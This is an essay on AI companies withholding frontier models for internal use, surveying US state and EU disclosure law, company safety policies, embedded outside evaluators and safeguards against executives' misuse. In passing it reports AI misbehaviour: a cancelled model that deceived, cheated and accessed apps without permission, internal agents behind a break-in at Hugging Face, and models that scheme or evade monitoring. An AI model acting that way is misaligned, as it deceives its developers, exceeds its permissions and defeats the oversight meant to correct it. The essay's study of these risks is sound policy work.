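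Anthropic's limits stop rivals from using Claude to build frontier models, but rivals can still use their own models. The limits alone don't justify Stratechery's inference that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models, because a company can refuse to help competitors without believing they should stop.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of a company accepting a loss. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. OpenAI cancelled the model while preparing to sell shares. But the loss may have been short, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November. Businesses might also have refused to buy an agent that deceived them, which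 would give even a company with no interest in public safety a reason to cancel it.

More information about internal use would help outsiders most. It is not known whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed the alignment check that OpenAI introduced for models before internal use. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short note on the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, says that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research. A base model is the version before a company trains it to behave as an assistant. Reusing it could be quite safe if the deception came from that later training, but otherwise OpenAI would be keeping some of the danger along with the benefit.

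The case of OpenAI's mathematics model doesn't show whether the company is withholding it out of caution or for private advantage. Mills cites the model as an example of how powerful unreleased models have become but doesn't explain why OpenAI is keeping it. OpenAI may consider it dangerous, find it too expensive to sell, or regard it as an unfinished experiment. Publishing the proofs was generous, but it doesn't show which of these is true.

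Most of the tests would fail if a company wanted a lead for safety reasons. Transformer reports a theory that Anthropic wants a large lead so that it can eventually pause and use its computing power for safety research. A company with that plan would behave just like one that wanted the lead for profit, until it used the lead to slow down. Anthropic's November pause in releasing new advanced models would fit either plan unless the company also slowed its own research.

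### A false choice

Asawa and Gonzalez reject the assumption, common in arguments about motive, that the public must either accept unsafe releases or let a few companies control the best models. They think both fears are legitimate, but that each side is so occupied with one that it has stopped looking for arrangements that would address both.

Asawa and Gonzalez compare AI with nuclear weapons, though they stress that the two technologies differ greatly. Governments kept weapon designs secret, but independent scientists understood the physics well enough to warn the public and oppose official policy. Fewer and fewer people outside AI companies know how the best models work or what they can do. Asawa and Gonzalez want well-funded public-interest institutions with enough expertise to study frontier models without publishing everything needed to build them. A company could then keep a dangerous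 model's weights private without also being the main authority on how dangerous it was.

The Stimson Center argues that stronger defences would make releases less dangerous and so reduce the reason to concentrate access. It criticises the US government for tightening control over models while proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of its cyber defence agency. Strengthening defences works better for software than for biology.

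Anthropic's choice in April 2026 was harder than these arguments make it sound. The institutions that Asawa and Gonzalez propose did not exist, Anthropic had no filters it trusted, and software maintainers needed time immediately. But it still could have admitted more defenders, let vetted partners use the model for other work, or restricted its own research use while it built the filters.

Opening up weaker models would not necessarily spread power either. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) compares two letters that AI companies and their employees published in July. One, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, called for wider use of open-weight models. The other, with more than 1,300 signatures, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. Scott argues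 that both are compatible with an outcome in which everyone depends on AI and a small group of companies helps write the rules for the most powerful models. Critics quoted in the summary of *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) likewise feared that a slowdown would strengthen the leading laboratories just as others were trying to catch up.

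## What must companies already disclose about models they use only internally?

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union don't require a company to tell the public that its staff are using a model unavailable to anyone else. Regulators learn somewhat more, usually in confidence. California and New York require a detailed public account of a model only when someone outside the company is given use of it, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one.

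### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risk, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so a limited release counts. Anthropic therefore deployed Mythos Preview when it gave the model to its Glasswing partners in April 2026, although nobody else could buy it. Lending a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment.

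Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The office keeps these summaries confidential, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

The state may therefore learn about a model after the public does. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement. If a company reports every 91 days and starts using a model at a random point in that cycle, there is a 46% chance that a reporting date falls within the first 42 days of use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites METR's estimate that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average in early 2026. The chance of a reporting date falling within a two-month gap is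 about two-thirds. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, so at least one reporting date would have fallen within that period.

Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally evades human oversight. The framework must cover how they protect the weights of unreleased models and how they review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The public can therefore read a company's general policy on internal use without learning which models it applies to.

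California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, even if the model is used only internally. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

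These two headings probably leave out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because no deaths, injuries or damage on that scale have come to light. OpenAI might have had to report it under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring. That heading applies only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

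A company that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The law may have more effect through employees, because it protects staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who uses the model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

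### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's definitions and both of its main duties: a public report when a model is deployed and a confidential summary of risks from internal use every three months. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

New York will be stricter than California in some ways. A company that wants a different reporting schedule will need the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it can just announce one. Developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. The maximum penalty will rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

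Large developers must also file a statement with the office every two years identifying themselves and some of their owners. New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). A regulator will then know which companies to ask about internal models, though the statement doesn't have to name those models.

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also make rules. It could use this power to define "extensive" internal use, which neither state's legislature defined. From 2028, its annual public report may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. California's equivalent report, due from 2027, covers only incidents. The New York office could therefore describe internal use in general terms, but it doesn't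 have to, and it must leave out trade secrets.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act contains no separate reporting duty for internal use. A company's duties for a general-purpose model begin when it places the model on the EU market, so they apply to a model used only internally if that use counts as placing it on the market.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, a passage that explains how to read the binding articles, points in several directions:

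- If a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties don't apply to a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, should "always" be subject to the relevant duties.
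- Models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market fall outside the definition altogether.

Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which sells products built on that code. It would be hard to argue that such work is inessential to providing a service. A model that only proved theorems for the company's mathematicians could much more plausibly be called purely internal.

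Even then, the company would face uncertainty over the word "always", which could override the exemption for internal processes or could mean only that a systemic-risk model can't escape the duties once it is on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the test about essential processes and people's rights but doesn't settle this point. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

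Pistillo sets out the case that the Act covers internal use. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A model usually needs tools, permissions and an interface to be useful inside a company, and adding them turns it into a system. Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" to cover a company's own use, which would leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

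The Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes into service. A laboratory might claim that a model helping to build its successor is doing scientific research. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that speeding up the development of a commercial product shouldn't qualify. They seem right about a model that also writes production code, because it isn't used "solely" for research. Pistillo, however, treats the scope of the Act as an open question.

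The argument also depends on where staff use the model. If Anthropic let staff in an EU office use an unreleased model, it would be supplying the model for its own use in the EU. If it limited the model to staff in San Francisco, the argument would need another provision, which covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that uses a system to automate research abroad and then shares the results with its European staff.

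The EU AI Act places one duty on companies that starts before release. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, or once it knows that it will. The Act also tells the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. But the duty to notify applies only to models that meet the Act's definition, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a research model the company never meant to sell.

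The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by expert working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, sets out one way to comply, though companies may choose another. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to give the EU's AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached, so the AI Office can get some warning before such a model exists.

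Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report with evidence about a particular model before they place it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Pistillo writes that this report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. The regulator would therefore learn about internal use after it had happened, if the company went on to release the model.

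Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies, demand information and require access to models. In principle it could use these powers to find out which models a company's staff are using, and a dispute over such a demand might finally bring the scope of the Act before a court.

| Duty | Trigger | Who is told | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York: transparency report | A third party gets the model for use | Everyone | By the day of deployment | The report, possibly with redactions |
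| California: internal-use summary | The company has assessed catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Nothing |
| New York: internal-use summary (from 2027) | The same | Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Perhaps general remarks in an annual report |
| EU: notification | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or will do so | European Commission | Within two weeks | Perhaps the model's name on a list |
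| EU Code: Model Report | Placing on the market, which may include some internal use | AI Office | Beforehand | No general right to the full report |

### What regulators can miss

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared these rules and a 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps, which they trace to product-safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product, finishes it and then sells it.

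Unclear scope causes the disputes over "extensive" use and the EU market. If a company gives a model to 20 engineers in March, 200 in April and all its staff in May, nobody can say when extensive use began. The federal bill has a clearer boundary, but one poorly suited to covering internal use. The bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but would prohibit non-compliant deployment only when a model left the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a very capable model internally for years without the prohibition applying.

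Rules with fixed assessment dates also work poorly for internal models, because staff can keep changing a model they don't have to release. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be a very different model, yet the company can describe each change as too small to report. If the model's ability on some task grew by 1% a day, it would be 82% better after 60 days. The EU's Code improves on this by tying new assessments to material changes instead of the calendar, but the company still decides which changes are material.

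Regulators still depend on the company for nearly everything they know about its internal models. Customers, researchers and journalists notice problems in a product on sale, but none of them can examine an internal model. Even a regulator with the power to demand documents must first know that there is something to ask about. The public learned of OpenAI's unnamed research prototype, for example, only through the Hugging Face break-in.

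The summaries the states require help with this but are hard to check, because neither state requires companies to send the underlying results. A company that ran a thousand careful tests and one that ran ten could both truthfully report that they found no catastrophic risk.

Kwon and Casper may be too pessimistic about EU disclosure rules. They expect the AI Office to receive only the general framework for internal models, because Model Reports are due when a model is placed on the market. But they also accept Pistillo's argument that putting an internal system into service places its model on the market. If that argument is right, a Model Report should be due before staff start using the system, unless an exemption applies.

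### When a company avoids duties by not releasing

Duties that apply only when a model is released give companies a reason to keep it internal. Suppose a company would earn $40 million by releasing a model and $30 million by using it only internally. If release triggered tests, paperwork and disclosures useful to rivals, at a total cost of $15 million, releasing the model would be worth only $25 million and the company would keep it internal. If internal use triggered the same duties, keeping the model would be worth only $15 million and the company would release it.

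AI Futures Notes lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the rules that might widen the internal–public gap in this way. It suggests, with little confidence, that these rules may do more harm than good. Kwon and Casper likewise warn that the most capable systems may stay where oversight is weakest.

The state laws probably give companies little incentive to keep a model internal. A developer can meet California's requirement with a system card, which Anthropic and OpenAI publish anyway, and the cost is trivial beside billions of dollars in sales. A company that delays a release also only postpones the duty. The incentive matters more for a model that has modest commercial value but is very useful in research, and it would grow if a release needed a regulator's approval.

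California's revenue threshold creates an odd incentive to withhold models. A well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model, withhold it, and stay below $500 million in revenue because it sold nothing. It would then not have to send the state summaries of internal risk. New York uses the same threshold.

AI Futures Notes raises a similar concern about making developers liable for the harm their models cause. Liability might discourage release without affecting internal use, which doesn't cause direct harm, according to the post. The Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later weakened that argument, because internal agents harmed an outside company that could have sued.

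### Company policies

Anthropic's scaling policy goes further than the state laws in one respect, by committing the company to publish information about some internal models. Since version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026, the company's risk reports have had to cover every publicly released model and any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

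The same day, Anthropic published its first report under this policy and opened Mythos Preview to internal use. The report did not cover the model. In April, the system card revealed the date internal use began, and readers then asked whether the report should have covered the model. Anthropic had already noticed enough progress during training to conduct its 24-hour review.

In Anthropic's defence, the policy depends on what the company has determined, and it may not have reached a view on the first day. It later admitted that it hadn't understood how risky the early versions were. A company trying to keep the model out of the report could also have avoided the question by waiting one more day before giving it to staff. Anthropic does not appear to have answered publicly. It could easily have added a sentence explaining that a stronger model was about to enter internal use.

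The policy worked better in August, when Anthropic's risk report disclosed Model 2. But the company still decides whether an internal model is risky enough to mention. California's law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under it, so promises in that framework are enforceable, while those in a separate voluntary policy are much easier to change.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have focused more on controlling internal use than on announcing it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier. It commits OpenAI to publishing test results for major deployments, but has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule for internal models. OpenAI did disclose Astra's possible critical cyber abilities before release, but it was planning to sell that model.

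Google's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, extended safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the higher threshold, as quoted by Pistillo, when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. Google also says it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. That could cover an unreleased model, but it doesn't include informing the public, and Google judges the risk itself.

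### Federal action

No US federal law requires companies to disclose internal models. AI developers made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

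Unlike a release-based rule, these controls could cover internal use, since an auditor may examine how a company manages models it doesn't sell. Whether they do will depend on the standards. The reported deadlines don't require a company to publish what its auditors find, and the government's separate arrangement for seeing models early applies to those a developer intends to share.

Members of Congress have put forward three larger proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's December comparison reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they would mean for a model that stays inside the company:

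- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on internal models would depend largely on how the new regulator used its powers.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A company that never released one wouldn't need that approval, which is the incentive problem in its strongest form.
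- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models before release. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could include the actions of internal models.

The SAFE AI Act would therefore do the most to address internal use, and it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months. By comparison, Anthropic took three and a half months in 2026 to go from giving staff an early version of Mythos Preview to selling Fable 5.

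### Concentrated power

Almost none of these rules concern what a company's leaders might do with a model that only they control. California and New York define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so their definitions wouldn't cover a model that helped an executive win an election by deception.

Cyberattacks and extortion count under the definition only when a model carries them out with "no meaningful human oversight". If an executive directed a model to break into a regulator's network, a human would be overseeing it, so the attack would fall outside that part of the definition. Ordinary criminal law would still apply, but the company wouldn't have to assess the risk or report it to the state under this heading.

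New York's ownership statements come closest to addressing power directly. A private developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, but a listed company has to name only owners of 50% or more. The stricter rule stopped applying to Anthropic when it joined the Nasdaq in November, though securities filings reveal much of the same information. A regulator can't tell from a company's ownership who may use its best model or for what.

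The EU has the broadest language. Its definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, and the Code lists democracy and the rule of law among the things it is meant to protect. On that basis, a regulator could reasonably ask whether a few executives had exclusive use of a model for political work, but it would first have to establish that the Act covers a model the company never put on the market.

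## What disclosure and oversight would make withholding legitimate?

A company can obey every disclosure law and sincerely fear what its model might do without having the right to decide alone who may use it. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, made this objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, soon after the dispute over the hidden limits on AI research in Claude Fable 5. He accepts that advanced AI is dangerous and that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful people with hard problems to solve, but he criticizes Anthropic's leaders because they "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

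Konwinski was writing about Anthropic secretly giving some customers worse answers. The objection also applies to withholding a model, because in both cases a private company makes a decision that affects people who had no say in it.

Good motives aren't enough to make withholding legitimate. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that whether power is justified depends on what people use it for, how they exercise it, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Anthropic used its control of Mythos Preview for a good purpose, giving defenders a head start. It exercised that control less well. Although it explained the restriction publicly, it gave excluded organisations no independent appeal. It also had no authority from a legislature to choose who was protected.

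Anthropic could reply that companies often decline to sell products. A carmaker can cancel a car it considers unsafe without asking permission, and nobody calls that an abuse of power. This is a good reply if the company also stops using the product. If its staff keep using it, other people may bear a risk they never accepted, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, and the company may gain an advantage over everyone without access to the model.

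Most private use needs no special justification. Banks, for example, write trading software for themselves and aren't expected to share it with the public. The amount of oversight a withheld model needs should therefore depend on how much harm it could do to outsiders and how much power it gives its owner. GPT-2 would have needed very little, but a model that can break into a well-defended network, or do much of the work of building its successor, needs far more.

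A company can limit its own power, but it needs outside help to make that power legitimate, because it can't authorise itself or judge complaints against itself. Disclosure makes outside control possible, since nobody can challenge a decision they haven't heard about. But disclosure isn't enough by itself, because a company could tell the public everything about a model and still let only its executives use it.

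### What the proposals would reveal

Stix and colleagues ended their 2025 report for Apollo Research with five recommendations on internal deployment:

1. Companies should extend their safety policies to internal models and check them for scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of their own.
2. They should write rules on who inside the company may use a model, and for what.
3. They should set up bodies to oversee that use.
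4. They should give selected outsiders, such as government agencies, information about it.
5. They should plan for emergencies together with governments.

The second and third of these would restrain a company's leaders as well as its models. But the public would learn little, and a company could write lenient rules for itself.

Kokotajlo would have companies tell the public much more. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he calls for chief executives to promise not to develop AGI in secret, and for companies and governments to adopt reporting rules that would make the promise hard to break. Once a company's models reached an agreed score on certain benchmarks, it would have to publish its best internal model's scores on every ability of interest. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, so that they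 could look for failures and study alignment. The company would publish a safety case, a document arguing that it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without prior approval.

Ten thousand researchers could find failures that a small team would miss. If each ran about 30 interactions, together they would have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100,000 interactions. Kokotajlo estimates that outside access would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking safety cases and studying models.

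The proposal would do less about the concentration of power. Kokotajlo accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, though more people would be arguing with them. The researchers would get access to the model only to study its safety, so businesses and rival laboratories would still lack it. Public scores would at least show how large the company's advantage was, and Kokotajlo thinks a small group would find it harder to seize power from a society that knew what was happening.

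OpenAI took a step towards public measurement on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay with perplexity figures for the company's models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of four, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never published these figures before, and that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Perplexity as usually defined can't be below one, so these figures must be on another scale, probably a logarithmic one.

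Pachocki wants all developers to use the same measure and to promise not to cross common limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he considers this urgent because he thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that progress might then outpace safety work.

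A company can measure perplexity while it is still training a model, so disclosing it could give outsiders warning of a powerful model before staff begin using it. System cards and safety cases usually don't provide that warning. But companies would have to test their models on the same text and make sure that no model had seen it in training. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, and perplexity would not reflect that improvement. Outsiders also couldn't use perplexity to learn who is using the model or why.

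Pachocki didn't propose a first limit. In a follow-up post on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that shared rules would stop careful laboratories from falling behind, and that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody answers those questions, the proposal is a useful disclosure by OpenAI and an invitation for its rivals to accept shared rules.

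| Proposal | What it would reveal | To whom | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: disclosure of internal use | How a company uses and oversees its internal models | Selected outsiders | Misalignment and concentrated power |
| Kokotajlo: public scores | How capable the best internal model is | Everyone | A large secret lead |
| Kokotajlo: research access | How internal models behave | At least 10,000 researchers | Misalignment |
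| Kokotajlo: public safety case | Why the company thinks it is safe to continue | Everyone | Bad judgement by a few insiders |
| Pachocki: perplexity figures | How well models predict text | Everyone | Abilities growing faster than monitoring |

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company's figures are more credible when outsiders can check them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which came from an earlier stage of development. Many of the risks also depend on procedures that evaluators can't observe from outside the company, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do when an alarm goes off.

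Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The company announced on 15 October that six METR staff had started. They have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), although Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

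METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which suggests that it isn't only trying to please the company. Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its models posed little catastrophic risk through automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees about the risk but considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

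OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations on 16 November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them or their successors | It can't freely publish what employees tell it |
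| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the software that monitors models | The first assessment covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December for its own pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI pays Transluce's computing costs but not its staff, and has to approve the people Transluce sends. Under the conditions listed in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team will see at least one internal-only model, including its unedited reasoning,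 and can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

The restriction on internal-only models is serious when a company withholds its best models. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests fail badly on an unreleased model, it can't tell the public. It can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings. The committee can act on them, so the assessment may well make OpenAI safer, but it would do much less to make the company answerable to anyone else.

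Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself wrote that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

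Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. That seems fair. The terms improve on testing finished models, and OpenAI accepted them though no law required it to.

### Redactions, delays and dismissals

Some redaction of evaluators' reports is unavoidable, but a company may also remove whatever embarrasses it.

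One protection is to let evaluators report that the company has removed material. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted its October assessment and whether the findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In an earlier review of Anthropic's work, METR (2026) judged redactions partly by their scope and partly by whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons. Apollo has similar rights at OpenAI, which can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

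Readers then know how much they are missing, but they still can't check the conclusion. In November 2026, for example, Liam Byrne, chair of the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's October assessment. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's work in Britain and Ireland, replied on 4 December. White refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote.

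Anthropic's fear of helping other developers is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from every elected representative. Many parliaments already let a few members read intelligence secrets under strict rules, and some of those secrets are more dangerous than a company's research statistics. A few legislators with expert advisers could read the full assessment in a secure room and tell their colleagues whether METR's summary was fair.

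*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. Security researchers commonly give software makers time for repairs too, but they often set a deadline. Without one, a company that never finished the repair could keep the finding private indefinitely.

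Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

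Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is inside OpenAI. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But the three employees wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

The terms OpenAI agreed to a month later could add to this caution. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so OpenAI would probably find out if an engineer tried to raise a concern quietly. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

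A better rule would let any employee speak privately to an embedded evaluator about safety or model misuse, and would protect the employee from being fired for doing so. The evaluator would decide whether to take the matter further. OpenAI could still punish someone who gave the same information to a competitor.

### Safeguards against leaders

The four assessments at OpenAI, as the companies describe them, all cover misbehavior by models, not what executives do with the models. An evaluator could find that a model follows instructions perfectly and has no hidden aims, but that would not protect anyone if the instructions came from a chief executive who wanted to ruin a political opponent.

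Kokotajlo wrote in a footnote that insiders would have to decide which uses of the models to allow and whether to track who does what with them. Banks and police forces routinely make such decisions, and they keep records of who looks up an account or a suspect. The same methods could restrain the leaders of an AI company.

| Safeguard | Against accidents | Against abuse by leaders |
|---|---|---|
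| Logs | Show what a model did before a failure | Show what each executive asked it to do |
| Permitted purposes | Keep an untested model away from vital systems | Forbid political or personal use |
| More than one approver | Catches mistakes in risky experiments | Stops one person from acting alone |
| Criteria for partners | Direct the model to people who can fix flaws | Prevent leaders from rewarding friends |
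| Expiry date | Forces a new look at the evidence | Stops an emergency power from becoming permanent |
| Appeal | Corrects a mistaken refusal | Gives outsiders a way to resist unfair treatment |

Logs are useful only if the people they record can't edit them. An outside body should hold a copy, and executives should have no way to use a model that isn't logged, including any "helpful only" version without safeguards. Suppose an executive makes 20 improper requests in a year, scattered among thousands of proper ones. A reviewer who read a random 5% of the requests would have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and reading 10% would raise the chance to 88%. Software could search the rest for warning signs. Some requests will concern legal advice or employees' private lives, so the reviewer needs a duty of confidentiality.

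Rules on permitted purposes have to be specific. A company could reasonably allow staff to use a withheld model for security work, safety research and ordinary programming, but forbid its use for lobbying, elections, or investigating critics and employees. Lobbying is legal, and the company could still do it with the models everyone else can buy. AI research is the hardest use to make rules for, because it may be both the most valuable use and the one that most extends the company's lead. The argument for having someone outside the company decide is therefore strongest for AI research.

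Requiring a second approver helps less than it seems if both approvers answer to the same boss. If each had an independent 50% chance of refusing an improper request, at least one would refuse 75% of the time, but only 50% of the time if the second always followed the first. When a chief executive wants to do something unusual with a model, at least one approver should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

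A company that gives partners early access to a model should publish its selection criteria in advance. For a model that finds software flaws, the criteria might be how many people depend on an organisation's software, whether the organisation can fix the flaws it finds, and whether it can keep the model secure. An organisation's nationality might also matter for security reasons, but the company should have to explain why. An excluded organisation should be able to appeal to someone outside the company and get an answer within days, because the head start lasts only months and an ordinary lawsuit would take too long.

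Finally, the permission to withhold a model should expire unless someone other than the company renews it. A sensible default is that the company must then stop its everyday use of the model, and may keep it only for safety research and repairs until it has something fit to release. This is safer than requiring automatic release, which could put a dangerous tool on sale, and unlike an expiry date with no consequences, it would give the company a reason to build safeguards quickly. The company would also share the disadvantages of the delay with its rivals and customers.

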